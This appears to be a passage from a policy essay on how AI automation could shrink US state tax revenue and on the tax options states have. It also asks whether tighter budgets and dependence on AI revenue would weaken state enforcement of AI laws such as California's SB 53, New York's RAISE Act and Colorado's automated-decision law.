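Agrawal and Fox argue that AI reinforces the classic trade-offs of federal systems. They expect income to shift from labor to capital, and tax bases to shift toward consumption and what they call market-based activity. States have faced similar problems before. Online shopping separated sellers from buyers, streaming replaced taxable disks with services that many states did not tax, and remote work separated employees from their offices. Whether sales tax should cover AI services is a similar question.

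Governments can also use AI to collect taxes, catch evasion, plan budgets and deliver services. Tax offices have always lacked information and staff, and AI eases both shortages. But how much a government saves depends heavily on labor-intensive services such as schools. A state that automates its tax office but still needs the same number of teachers will save little, because education employs more than half of all state and local workers.

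Larger governments stand to gain more because they have more data and can spread the cost of a system over more people. An audit system that cost $10 million to build would cost about $17 per resident in Wyoming and about 25 cents in California. Agrawal and Fox therefore worry about fairness between places, and also about transparency. They think cooperation between states becomes more valuable because states could pool their data.

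Their argument seems right about the kinds of problems states will face, but even familiar problems can do damage states haven't seen before if they arrive quickly. States needed 26 years to win the power to tax most online sales. A state that lost 9 percent of its revenue in three years would have to settle similar questions about AI in a few legislative sessions.

### What the law allows

A state can tax an out-of-state company only if the company has a sufficient connection to the state, called nexus. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* that a company can have this connection without any staff or buildings in the state. The South Dakota law in that case covered sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or at least 200 transactions a year in the state. An AI company with no office in Ohio must therefore collect Ohio's sales tax if it sells enough there and Ohio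 taxes what it sells.

Large sales in a state can also create the connection it needs to tax a company's profit, as the Legislative Analyst's Office explains. A 1959 federal law exempts companies whose only activity in a state is seeking orders for physical goods. A company selling chips might qualify, but one selling AI subscriptions could not, since a subscription is not a physical good.

A state can tax only the share of a multistate company's profit that apportionment assigns to it. For companies that divide their profit between California and other places, California's share averaged 8.8 percent in 2023. Of the 44 states with corporate income taxes, 34 apportion profit mainly by the share of a company's sales that go to customers in the state. The older formula also counted the shares of the company's property and payroll in the state.

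The formula for dividing a corporation's profit among states matters a great deal to a state that loses jobs. In an example from the Legislative Analyst's Office, a corporation has a fifth of its payroll and property in California but makes a twentieth of its sales there. The older formula assigned about 15 percent of the profit to California, and the sales formula assigns 5 percent. Under the sales formula, if a Connecticut insurer automates its claims department, most of the extra taxable profit goes to the states where its customers live.

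On the other hand, a company can reduce its tax under the sales formula only by giving up customers, not by moving its staff. If Connecticut returned to the older formula, it could tax more of the insurer's profit, but it would also give the insurer a reason to employ fewer people there.

Courts give states a good deal of freedom to choose a formula, but they apply two tests, according to the Tax Foundation. The tax must be rationally related to what the company does in the state. And if every state used the same formula, together they must not tax more than 100 percent of a company's profit. A state therefore couldn't tax all the profit of companies based there and also a share of the profit of companies that only sell there, because if every state did so, many companies would be taxed twice on some of their profit.

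Congress added another limit in 1998 with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which it made permanent in 2016. The act forbids states to tax internet access or to single out electronic commerce. A state generally can't tax something sold online if it leaves the same thing untaxed in a shop or by mail. A sales tax on all software is fairly safe, but a tax on legal advice from a chatbot would invite a lawsuit in a state that doesn't tax legal advice from a lawyer.

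### What California's options would raise

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Comparing Options to Raise and Lower Taxes* (2026) rates California's tax options by how fast the revenue would grow, how much it would swing from year to year and who would pay. The table gives some of these ratings and the official estimate for the state's new software tax. The last column is an inference from how each tax works.

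| Option in California | Yearly revenue (billions of dollars) | Who mostly pays | Yearly swings | If wages fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on prewritten software | 2 | Businesses and their customers | Small | Mostly holds |
| Sales tax on consumer services | 10 to 15 | Ordinary residents | Small | Falls, but less than wages |
| Top income tax rates kept by Proposition 3 | 5 to 15 | Top 2 percent of taxpayers | Very large | Holds if owners stay |
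| Corporation tax rate up 2 points | 1 to 3 | Shareholders and customers, many elsewhere | Large | Holds if profits are taxable |
| Business property taxed at market value | 10 to 15 | Property owners, some elsewhere | Small | Holds for some years |

Of these taxes, those that raise large, steady revenue fall on ordinary residents or need a constitutional amendment. Revenue from taxes on capital income swings widely. The office warns that combining several of these taxes to raise tens of billions of dollars a year would be much riskier and harder to predict.

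### Software and AI services

California's sales tax has covered software on a disk but not the same software downloaded or used over the internet. Governor Newsom signed a law in June 2026 that extends the tax to downloaded and online software from January 2027. The state expects this to raise about $900 million a year for its general fund and $1.1 billion for local governments, according to BDO's *California Moves to Subject Digital Prewritten Software to Sales and Use Tax*. About half of other states already tax remotely accessed software or other digital products in some form, according to Nossaman's *Vital News* (2026). Utah expanded its sales tax to digital products in July, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

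When Newsom proposed the tax, Bloomberg Tax expected it to affect AI software companies as well as Microsoft, Salesforce and Oracle (*Newsom Pitches Software Tax to Raise Billions in New Revenue*, 2026). That would make it a modest state version of the token tax. If an insurer in Los Angeles pays $10,000 a year for an AI service that replaces a $60,000 clerk, a combined state and local sales tax of 9 percent raises $900, a quarter of the $3,600 in state taxes that the clerk paid in the earlier example. It is still uncertain how many AI services the tax will cover because, according to Megally and Karpchuk (2026), the law leaves open important questions about cloud services and software bundles.

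The sales tax exempts custom software, meaning programs that a developer writes for one client. This exemption may become a large gap. A company that used to buy a standard billing program can now have an AI agent write one, and it would owe sales tax only on the AI service, if at all.

Businesses would make a large share of the newly taxed purchases. The Legislative Analyst's Office considers this a flaw for the same reason economists usually advise against taxing machines. Companies that buy software would pay the tax while those that write their own would not, and customers would pay through higher prices. The office suggested taxing a wider range of digital products and giving business purchases a lower rate or an exemption, as Connecticut, Iowa, Maryland and New Jersey do. But an exemption would also cover the insurer's AI, so the more efficient tax would do less to replace the clerk's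 taxes.

As a compromise, Maryland has taxed data and information technology services at 3 percent, half its usual sales tax rate, since July 2025. It expected to raise roughly half a billion dollars a year, mainly from businesses. A Maryland firm can't avoid the tax by hiring a consultant in Virginia, because the tax depends on where the customer uses the service. But a firm with offices in both states can try to show that its Virginia office uses it.

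Revenue from a software tax should hold up fairly well if wages fall, because companies that replace workers buy more software. It would probably swing less than income tax revenue. For California's proposed tax, first-year revenue is the least certain because customers may rush to buy before the tax starts in January. Business groups oppose the tax regardless of how much it would raise. *Opposition to Governor's 2026-27 Proposed Tax Increase on Software Users* (Blocker, 2026), written for the California Taxpayers Association, argues that it would overturn nearly a century of taxing only physical goods and raise costs for almost every resident and business.

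Taxing services that households buy, such as repairs and entertainment, would raise at least five times as much without taxing companies' purchases. This tax comes closest to the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. A retiree living on AI shares and a laid-off clerk would both pay it, though the clerk is less able to afford it. A state could return some of the money to poorer households, but it would then have less for schools.

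### Advertising

Search engines and social networks are free to use, so states collect no sales tax on their use. Johnson argues in *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* that advertising pays for these services, so states should tax it as they tax things people buy directly. The same argument would apply to a free chatbot that shows advertisements.

Maryland has had the most trouble with this idea. Its tax on digital advertising takes 2.5 to 10 percent of a company's revenue from advertisements shown in the state, depending on the company's worldwide size. The tax has raised about $90 million a year, compared with a projected $250 million, and after years of lawsuits the state may have to refund much of the money, according to CPA Practice Advisor. If a state had already spent the money, it would have to find the refunds elsewhere in its budget.

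Maryland's tax on online advertising takes a share of revenue, whether or not the company makes a profit. Tax Notes (2023) calls such levies turnover taxes and counts them as taxes on consumption, not income. Maryland's is vulnerable under the Internet Tax Freedom Act because it covers online advertisements but not newspaper or television advertisements. Kim and Shanske argue in *State Digital Services Taxes* that states may levy such taxes, and that users get the free services in exchange for watching advertisements and giving up their data. A state could argue that this exchange makes targeted online advertising a different product from newspaper advertising. Applying the ordinary sales tax to all advertising would be safer, though local newspapers and broadcasters would then pay too.

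Revenue from a tax on advertising would probably hold up for a while if wages fell, since advertising need not shrink when companies replace their staff. Over time, advertisers would pay less to reach people who have less to spend.

### High earners

In November 2026, California voters approved Proposition 3 and rejected a tax on billionaires' assets, as Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) report in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*. Proposition 3 keeps income tax rates on high incomes at 10.3 to 12.3 percent. Without it, those rates would have gone back to 9.3 percent after 2030. According to the California Secretary of State's *Provides Permanent Funding for Schools and Health Care*, only the top 2 percent of taxpayers pay the higher rates, but they pay about half of the state's income tax.

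The tax would still raise money if wages fell, because it taxes gains on shares the same way as pay, but its revenue depends on the stock market. A single person with $2 million of taxable income, most of it from selling shares, pays about $44,400 a year more than they would at a 9.3 percent rate. If a weak market cuts that income to $400,000, the extra tax falls to $290. The state expects the tax to raise from $5 billion in a weak year to $15 billion in a strong one. The measure puts some of the revenue into reserves, but a long slump would use them up.

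High earners can also leave. California's Legislative Analyst's Office considered an additional 1 percent tax on income above $1 million, which would raise the top rate from 13.3 to 14.3 percent, and warned that it would add to an existing problem of millionaires moving out. Someone with an income of $10 million would pay roughly $90,000 more, but the state would lose about $1.3 million if that person moved away. The state would lose revenue overall if more than about one in 15 such people left because of the increase.

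Evidence from California suggests that few top earners leave when their state taxes rise. The state's 2012 increase in top rates led about 0.8 percent of people in the new top bracket to move away the next year, according to a study by Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu. But those who stayed reported less income, and the two responses together cost California about 45 percent of the extra revenue in the first year. Proposition 3 carries less risk because it keeps rates that people have already had 14 years to react to.

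Remote work may make leaving easier. *State and Local Tax Policy in a Time of Telework* (Agrawal and Chen, 2026) found that teleworkers are more likely than other workers to move to another state, and that their state taxes fall more when they move. *Lessons on State and Local Income Taxes from the Twenty-first Century* (Agrawal, 2026) concludes that mobility can limit how much states redistribute from rich to poor. Many of the people who gain most from AI do computer work that they could do from a state without an income tax, such as Texas.

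The billionaire tax that California voters rejected, Proposition 40, was meant to prevent this kind of escape. It would have taken 5 percent of the net worth of anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and had more than $1 billion, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Leaving after that date would not have avoided the tax. Supporters hoped it would raise about $100 billion. But courts might not have accepted the date, and billionaires who left for good would have stopped paying state income tax, as California Budget Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* pointed out. A one-time tax would also have been a poor way to replace a permanent loss of wage taxes.

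California could also tax the gains on shares that owners hold until they die. Heirs currently owe no income tax on those gains. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects that taxing them when the heirs sell would raise between $1 billion and $3 billion a year. It thinks the effect on investment would be modest because the investor would not be the one paying the tax. An AI founder who planned to leave shares to their children would still have a reason to move.

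None of this helps a state that has lost its office jobs and has few rich residents. Mississippi, for example, could adopt California's tax rates and still collect very little.

### Company profits

Taxing profit by sales has the advantage that a company owes California the same tax if it moves its California employees to Nevada and sells as much as before. The Legislative Analyst's Office also expects much of a higher rate to fall on customers and shareholders in other states. It sees some risk that companies would stop selling in California altogether, though they would lose a market of 39 million people. The risk would be greater for a small state that raised its rate very high.

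Foreign affiliates are a larger source of lost revenue. An AI company could move profit out of the country by placing the rights to its model in a foreign subsidiary and paying that subsidiary to use them. California lets multinational companies leave most foreign affiliates out of the tax calculation. The office thinks that ending this option would raise revenue but that large companies' reactions would be hard to predict. Foreign governments might also retaliate.

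The tax base should grow if income moves from wages to profit, though immediate deductions for new equipment would delay the revenue in many states.

### Charges for AI layoffs

A state could instead charge the employer that cuts the jobs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that give notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI or other automation contributed. Few if any did so in the first months, although there was no charge for ticking it. Companies would be even less likely to tick the box if they were charged for it.

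States already collect the pay records that would show who had lost work, and they could collect a layoff charge through their unemployment insurance systems. But a state that imposed the charge alone would become a riskier place to hire. If Connecticut did so, an insurer choosing between Hartford and Charlotte for a new office would count the future charge as a cost of choosing Hartford. The state would also collect the charge only once, when the jobs disappeared, but it would lose the income tax from those jobs every year.

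Most new state AI laws cover how people use AI rather than tax, according to CPA Practice Advisor. *The Inevitability of Robo-Taxes*, an opinion article on the same site, predicts that job losses will reduce state income and sales tax receipts badly enough to make states tax automation. A state in that position might well try, but the tax would be easier to avoid than almost any other on this list.

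### Land and buildings

A 1 percent property tax on an $8 million office building and the $2 million of land under it collects $100,000 a year. If the owner adds $4 million of floors, the bill rises to $140,000. A 5 percent tax on the land alone would also collect $100,000, and the bill would stay the same however much the owner built. The owner can't move the land or make less of it, so the land tax gives nobody a reason to leave or to build less.

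A land tax can collect some of the gains from AI. When well-paid AI workers crowd into San Francisco, they push up land prices, and landowners gain without doing anything. California collects little of this gain because its constitution bases property tax on the purchase price, with increases of at most 2 percent a year until the next sale. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that taxing business property at market value would raise $10 billion to $15 billion a year. About 40 percent would go to schools, which would free state money for other things. This change would require voters to amend the constitution, and they narrowly rejected a similar measure in 2020.

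Property tax revenue would hold up for years after wages fell, partly because homeowners who lose their jobs still owe the tax. States could let them postpone payment until they sell their homes. A town that has lost its main employer gains least from a land tax, because its land is no longer worth much.

### Owning shares instead of taxing them

A state can tax an AI company only in proportion to its customers there, but it can buy shares in any publicly traded company. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes ownership of capital among the possible responses. If profits rise as wages fall, a fund that owns a broad mix of shares gains value, wherever the companies and their owners are located.

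The best-known American example is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals. The fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Since 2018 the state has also drawn about 5 percent of the fund's five-year average value each year, so that one bad year in the market doesn't cause a large budget shortfall.

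Most states have no oil money to start a fund with. To replace the $2 billion a year that the example state lost, a fund paying out 5 percent a year would need $40 billion. If the state saved $500 million a year and earned 5 percent after inflation, reaching $40 billion would take 33 years. The state would have to find the $500 million through taxes or spending cuts. Alaskan politicians argue every year over how to split their fund's income between dividends and public services.

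An investment fund would add to California's existing risk, because a market crash would reduce both its income tax revenue and the fund's value. Ohio has fewer shareholders to tax, so a fund would protect it more. A state that expects rapid automation has reason to start a fund early, because one created after job losses begin would be too small to help.

### Cooperation between states

States could ease tax competition by agreeing not to compete, but no outside body enforces such agreements, and a state can gain a lot by breaking one. In 2019, after years of paying companies to move back and forth across their border in Kansas City, Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop offering incentives for such moves. In December 2025 Kansas agreed to help pay for a stadium that would bring the Chiefs football team over from Missouri.

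Agreements about tax administration have lasted longer, because no member loses much by keeping to them. About two dozen states use common definitions and rules for sales tax, which makes it simpler for a company to collect the tax in all of them. They could also agree on a definition of AI services, so that the same subscription didn't count as software in one state and as an untaxed service in the next. Pooling tax data, as Agrawal and Fox suggest, would also help small states find profits that companies don't report anywhere.

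When states compete on taxes, a national minimum tax can work better than a promise not to compete. Spain's regions set their own wealth tax rates, and Madrid set its rate to zero when the others did not. *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano, 2025) found that five years later the number of wealthy people in Madrid had grown 10 percent relative to other regions. In 2022 the national government introduced its own tax on large fortunes and let people subtract what they had paid their region. Wealthy Madrid residents then owed the national tax anyway, so the region gained little by keeping its rate at zero. Congress could do the same with a federal tax on capital income that gave credit for state taxes.

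### Sharing national revenue

A national government can also tax profits wherever the owners live in the country and pass some of the money to states or provinces. Canada does this through equalization, which paid about C$26 billion to provinces in 2025-26, more than half of it to Quebec. The federal government makes up much of the shortfall for provinces whose fiscal capacity is below a ten-province average. A province can't get more by cutting its own taxes, because the equalization formula ignores the rates it charges.

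In a simplified version of Canada's equalization program, average income is C$60,000 a person and the average tax rate is 10 percent, so the average province can raise C$6,000 a person. A province with an average income of C$50,000 can raise C$5,000 a person and receives C$1,000 to make up the difference. If automation cuts its average income to C$45,000, it can raise only C$4,500, but the payment rises to about C$1,500. The province's budget barely changes, although its residents' average income has fallen by 10 percent.

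Canada's equalization payments protect a province much better than anything an American state has, but they have gaps. They are based on a weighted average of earlier years, so they rise slowly after a sudden loss. Provinces above the average get nothing until they fall below it. The total grows with the national economy, so if one province's losses pile up, its larger payments may come partly out of the other provinces' share. A province that receives payments also gains little from attracting new income, because its payment falls by much of what it collects. If automation cut wages by the same percentage everywhere, no province would fall further behind the average and the formula would pay nothing extra.

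A country needs a different arrangement for losses that every province shares. Germany has one for corporate profits, since its states automatically receive half of the corporation tax. In 1972, under President Nixon, the United States began sharing federal revenue with state and local governments with few conditions, and it paid out more than $80 billion in all. Congress cut the states out of the program in 1980 and ended it for local governments in 1986, after federal deficits had grown.

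## Would weaker budgets leave AI less well overseen?

Congress stopped sharing revenue with the states after its own deficits grew, and a state short of money also has to choose what to cut. It could neglect regulation, including the regulation of AI. States have passed most of the American law written specifically for AI, so rapid automation could weaken the governments that are supposed to oversee it. A poorer state might lose the people who enforce its AI laws, be lenient with companies whose employees pay much of its income tax, or give up the laws to keep federal grants.

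### Who enforces state AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). These are risks of events that would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

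New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sends the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

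Colorado's AI law covers decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The first version, from 2024, never took effect. Industry criticized it, attempts to amend it stalled, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to June 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The governor had called that legislative session largely to close a budget gap left by the federal budget law of July 2025, so lawmakers dealt with the shortfall and the AI law in the same week.

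In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when software helps make such a decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's part in it, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider. The new law drops the impact assessments, the reports to the attorney general and the duty to take care to avoid discrimination, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

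The attorney general enforces Colorado's law too, but may not be able to start on time. In April a federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing the old law or any replacement until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The state filed draft rules in August and took comments until October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Business groups asked that day for changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

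### What the enforcement costs

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody |
| Who can go to court | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Staff | 10 posts requested | The law sets no number | 0.4 of a post, for one year |
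| Money | $2.8 million a year requested | Companies pay the running costs | $46,190, for one year |

The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's requests of two posts and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services, and eight posts and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice. As of March, the committee had not acted on them.

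California will spend $251 billion from its general fund in 2026-27, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget*. If the legislature granted both requests for SB 53, enforcement would take about $2.8 million a year, or one dollar in every $89,000. The budget also includes $668 million for interest on money the state borrowed for unemployment benefits, enough to fund SB 53 enforcement at that level for more than 230 years.

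Colorado's funding covers less than five months of a lawyer's time to write the rules. State analysts first estimated the cost at $100,403 and 0.8 of a post, then halved that estimate after hearing from the Department of Law, according to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). The department gets no extra money once the rules are written. In its *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), the Colorado Legislative Council Staff assumes that the department will investigate AI complaints as its existing resources allow, alongside other complaints about deceptive business practices. Colorado's courts, insurance regulator and technology office also get no new money for the law.

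These sums look even smaller next to what AI companies pay their staff. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. California's whole request for SB 53 was less than the average stock pay of two OpenAI employees. Meta reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay one researcher $250 million over four years, which averages about 22 times the SB 53 request per year.

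A regulator can check whether a company has published a plan without hiring star researchers. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act also make it a violation for a company to break its own plan, and proving that takes someone who understands how the company tests its models. For SB 53, California's Department of Justice asked for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. A separate bill, SB 69, would have the department build its own AI expertise, which it expected to cost $7 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis. That is more than three times its request for SB 53.

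Litigation would use up the money quickly. In the same agenda, the department asks for three positions and $1.1 million a year to sue illegal gambling sites, and expects to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, the $2.2 million for SB 53 would support two to four cases at a time if the staff did nothing else. The fines are also small, since a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a plan.

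### Would a state in trouble cut these offices?

The Legislative Analyst's Office expects California to need large, lasting cuts or revenue increases within a couple of years if the stock market crashes. Abolishing all ten SB 53 posts would close less than one ten-thousandth of a $30 billion annual deficit. A legislature that compared costs and benefits one program at a time would keep them.

States that need to cut spending quickly freeze hiring and eliminate vacant posts, as 14 governors proposed for fiscal 2027, so the offices with the highest turnover shrink most. Suppose 25 percent of a state's AI specialists leave each year because companies pay them much more, compared with 10 percent of its other employees. After a two-year freeze, the state would have 56 percent of its AI specialists and 81 percent of its other employees, even though nobody decided to weaken AI enforcement.

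Many state pollution agencies shrank after the 2007-09 recession. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group founded by a former federal enforcement official, compared their budgets in 2008 and 2018 in *The Thin Green Line* (2019). It found that 30 states had cut funding for pollution control, 16 of them by more than 20 percent, and that 40 states had cut staff. But Texas cut this spending by about a third while its total budget grew a great deal, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Legislatures that already disliked a regulator may use a recession as an opportunity to cut it. The report also measures funding and staffing rather than pollution, so it doesn't show how much worse enforcement became.

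Lawmakers acknowledged the problem more clearly in labor law. In 2003, during a budget crisis, California passed the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue employers for penalties that the state would otherwise have had to pursue. The legislature wrote in the act that staffing at the labor enforcement agencies had declined and would probably not keep up with the growth of the workforce. The state received three quarters of the penalties. Private lawsuits took over some of the work that more inspectors would have done, but employers complained for two decades that the law encouraged weak claims, and the state revised it in 2024.

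Individuals can't sue under the RAISE Act or Colorado's law, so if a state's attorney general doesn't enforce its law, nobody else can. New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law. If an understaffed office left those reports unread, outsiders would have little chance of noticing before the office's first annual report, due in January 2028, and perhaps not even then.

A state audit in December 2025 called New York City's enforcement of its law on AI in hiring ineffective, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs a company that sells AI compliance tools. The audit found that 75 percent of calls about hiring software to the city's help line went to the wrong place. The city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city was not in a budget crisis at the time, which suggests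 that the quality of enforcement depends on much more than the size of the budget.

California's Office of Emergency Services will collect reports of AI incidents, and a bigger budget would not by itself make it good at the job. In 2018 the office expected a new emergency call system to cost $132 million over five years and to be ready by 2022. It has spent $456.6 million on it since 2019 and now expects to finish in 2030.

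Budget cuts probably threaten existing regulators more than dedicated AI offices. States already have agencies that oversee insurance, lending, medicine and hiring, where AI makes or influences decisions. These agencies cost far more than an AI office, so cutting them saves more. Colorado has relied on them most heavily, since it assumes that existing staff will absorb the work of enforcing its AI law. If that staff shrinks by a fifth, enforcement of the law will shrink too, but the state budget will not show this as a separate cut.

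### Can fees protect a regulator?

New York's RAISE Act charges large developers for the office's running costs. None of them may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If the office cost as much as California's request and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay about $560,000, or roughly 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the charge could cover.

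Fees could also pay for a much stronger office. Fifty specialists at $1 million each would cost the same five companies $10 million apiece, which is trivial next to what they spend on computing, and would take no money from schools. So the reply that oversight is cheap seems correct for the companies that build the largest models. It is weaker for a law like Colorado's, which covers every landlord, lender and employer that uses such software, because the state has no short list of rich companies to bill.

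States can also divert fee money to other spending. California keeps the penalties that companies pay for breaking consumer law in a separate fund, which the attorney general uses to enforce that law. Even as the AI boom raised tax revenue, the state lent $130 million from this fund to its general fund in 2024-25 and another $150 million in 2025-26, with no mandatory repayment date. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee expected the fund's balance to fall from $216 million to $1.9 million within two years. Meanwhile, the governor wanted to use the same fund for four posts to enforce another AI law, the California AI Transparency Act.

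Hiring rules can also apply to fee-funded offices. When California put its employees on unpaid leave in 2009, it included many at agencies funded by industry fees, although their leave saved the general fund nothing.

A regulator may also go easy on the companies that fund it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that lived on fees from savings banks, got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual, according to a Senate investigation. Its examiners recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank but rarely took formal action before it failed in 2008. Savings banks could also switch regulators by changing their charters, which gave the agency another reason to be lenient. With five companies paying, New York's office would depend on each for about a fifth of its money. But the incentive to be lenient is weaker than it was in banking, because a developer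 can't choose a different New York regulator, and if one left the state, the law would let the department bill the others for its share.

### Depending on the companies it regulates

Fees matter little compared with taxes. Part of California's income tax now comes from people who own shares in AI companies or work for them. Suppose an AI company has 4,000 employees in the state, each with $1.5 million a year in taxable stock pay, and California collects about 11 percent of it. The state would get $660 million a year, 300 times what its Department of Justice requested to enforce SB 53. An official who compared the two figures would have a strong reason to avoid annoying the company.

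The true risk is smaller, because few employees would move if the company shifted its headquarters, and California can tax stock pay for work already done there. SB 53 also applies to companies wherever they are based, so it would still cover a developer that moved to Texas but kept selling in California. The company can still threaten to take away jobs and tax revenue, and the threat may work even if the company would not carry it out.

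California's record gives this worry some support. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down and a new state board. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and his veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He said he objected because the bill focused on the size of models rather than on how people use them. SB 53, a less strict bill that followed a year later, mainly requires plans and reports. Trade associations including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it.

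In 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. The Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving California if the plan failed, though the company denied that it intended to leave. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the plan, he listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the concessions he had won, along with commitments on safety. Bonta's office also enforces SB 53. He may have given up nothing in return for the promise, but he evidently valued it.

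Other evidence suggests that tax dependence is not the main thing holding states back. California depends most on tax revenue from AI, yet it was the first state to regulate catastrophic risks from the largest models, and in June 2026 it began extending its sales tax to online software over the industry's objections. Colorado gets far less of its revenue from AI companies but weakened its AI law more than California did. Lobbying also works in states with no AI wealth to lose, because banks, hospitals and employers everywhere want to avoid filing impact assessments.

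The nearest comparison is states that depend on oil and gas revenue. In 2014, North Dakota limited how much natural gas companies could burn off at oil wells. In 2015, after oil prices had collapsed, state regulators gave companies ten more months to meet the next target. The companies had argued that pipelines and processing plants were behind schedule, which may well have been true. Still, the state relaxed its rule just as its main source of revenue was shrinking, and California might be tempted to do the same after an AI crash. If so, dependence on AI revenue would be most dangerous in a bust, when the state would want the companies to restore the revenue it had lost.

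*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares state and federal examiners, who take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. Because both inspected the same banks, differences in the ratings reflected the examiners. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often, and states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The paper links the gap to the different weights that state and federal examiners gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. It found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient out of self-interest, such as the hope of a job at a bank. AI is a different industry, but the result suggests that a state regulator is often more lenient than a federal one enforcing the same rules.

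### Grants with conditions

The federal government can also use a state's need for money against its AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation that named Colorado's law, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft. Government Technology reported that states that do not comply risk losing broadband money Congress had approved. The money at risk is what states have left after paying for internet connections, roughly half of a $42 billion program. The federal government also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

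The federal government allotted Colorado about $826 million of the broadband money, nearly 18,000 times what the state set aside to write its AI rules. Suppose a fifth of that allotment were at stake and the state thought it had a one in four chance of losing it. Keeping the law would then have an expected cost of about $41 million. Legislators would have to believe the law was worth more than that to residents, which would be harder to believe in a year when they were closing schools.

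One precedent suggests such conditions work. In 1984 Congress told states to raise their drinking age to 21 or lose part of their federal highway money. South Dakota sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987. It stood to lose 5 percent of those funds, less than half a percent of its budget, yet every state had complied by 1988.

The Supreme Court has also limited the conditions Congress can attach to grants. Congress must state a condition clearly before states accept the money, the condition must relate to the purpose of the grant, and the threat of losing money must not amount to coercion. In 2012 the court ruled that Congress could not take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the program, because that money made up more than a tenth of an average state's budget. The broadband program, created in 2021, has no condition about AI laws, so states would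 have a good argument in court, though Congress could add such conditions to future grants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a federal budget bill provision that would have tied some broadband money to a pause on state AI regulation.

Colorado is weak evidence that the threat has worked. Its legislature postponed the law four months before the order, and industry had attacked the law since 2024. Changing the law didn't end the federal pressure either. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. According to the title of an Arnold & Porter article, the Federal Trade Commission was not satisfied with the narrower version. New York signed the final RAISE Act three months after the order, so the broadband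 money was not enough to stop at least one large state.

Automation would increase this leverage less than one might expect. If an average state lost 9 percent of its tax revenue and nothing else changed, the federal share of its revenue would rise only from 34.2 to 35.7 percent. The state's need for each additional dollar would increase more. A legislature with a few weeks of reserves may settle a dispute over a grant that it could afford to litigate for two years if its reserves were full.

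### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

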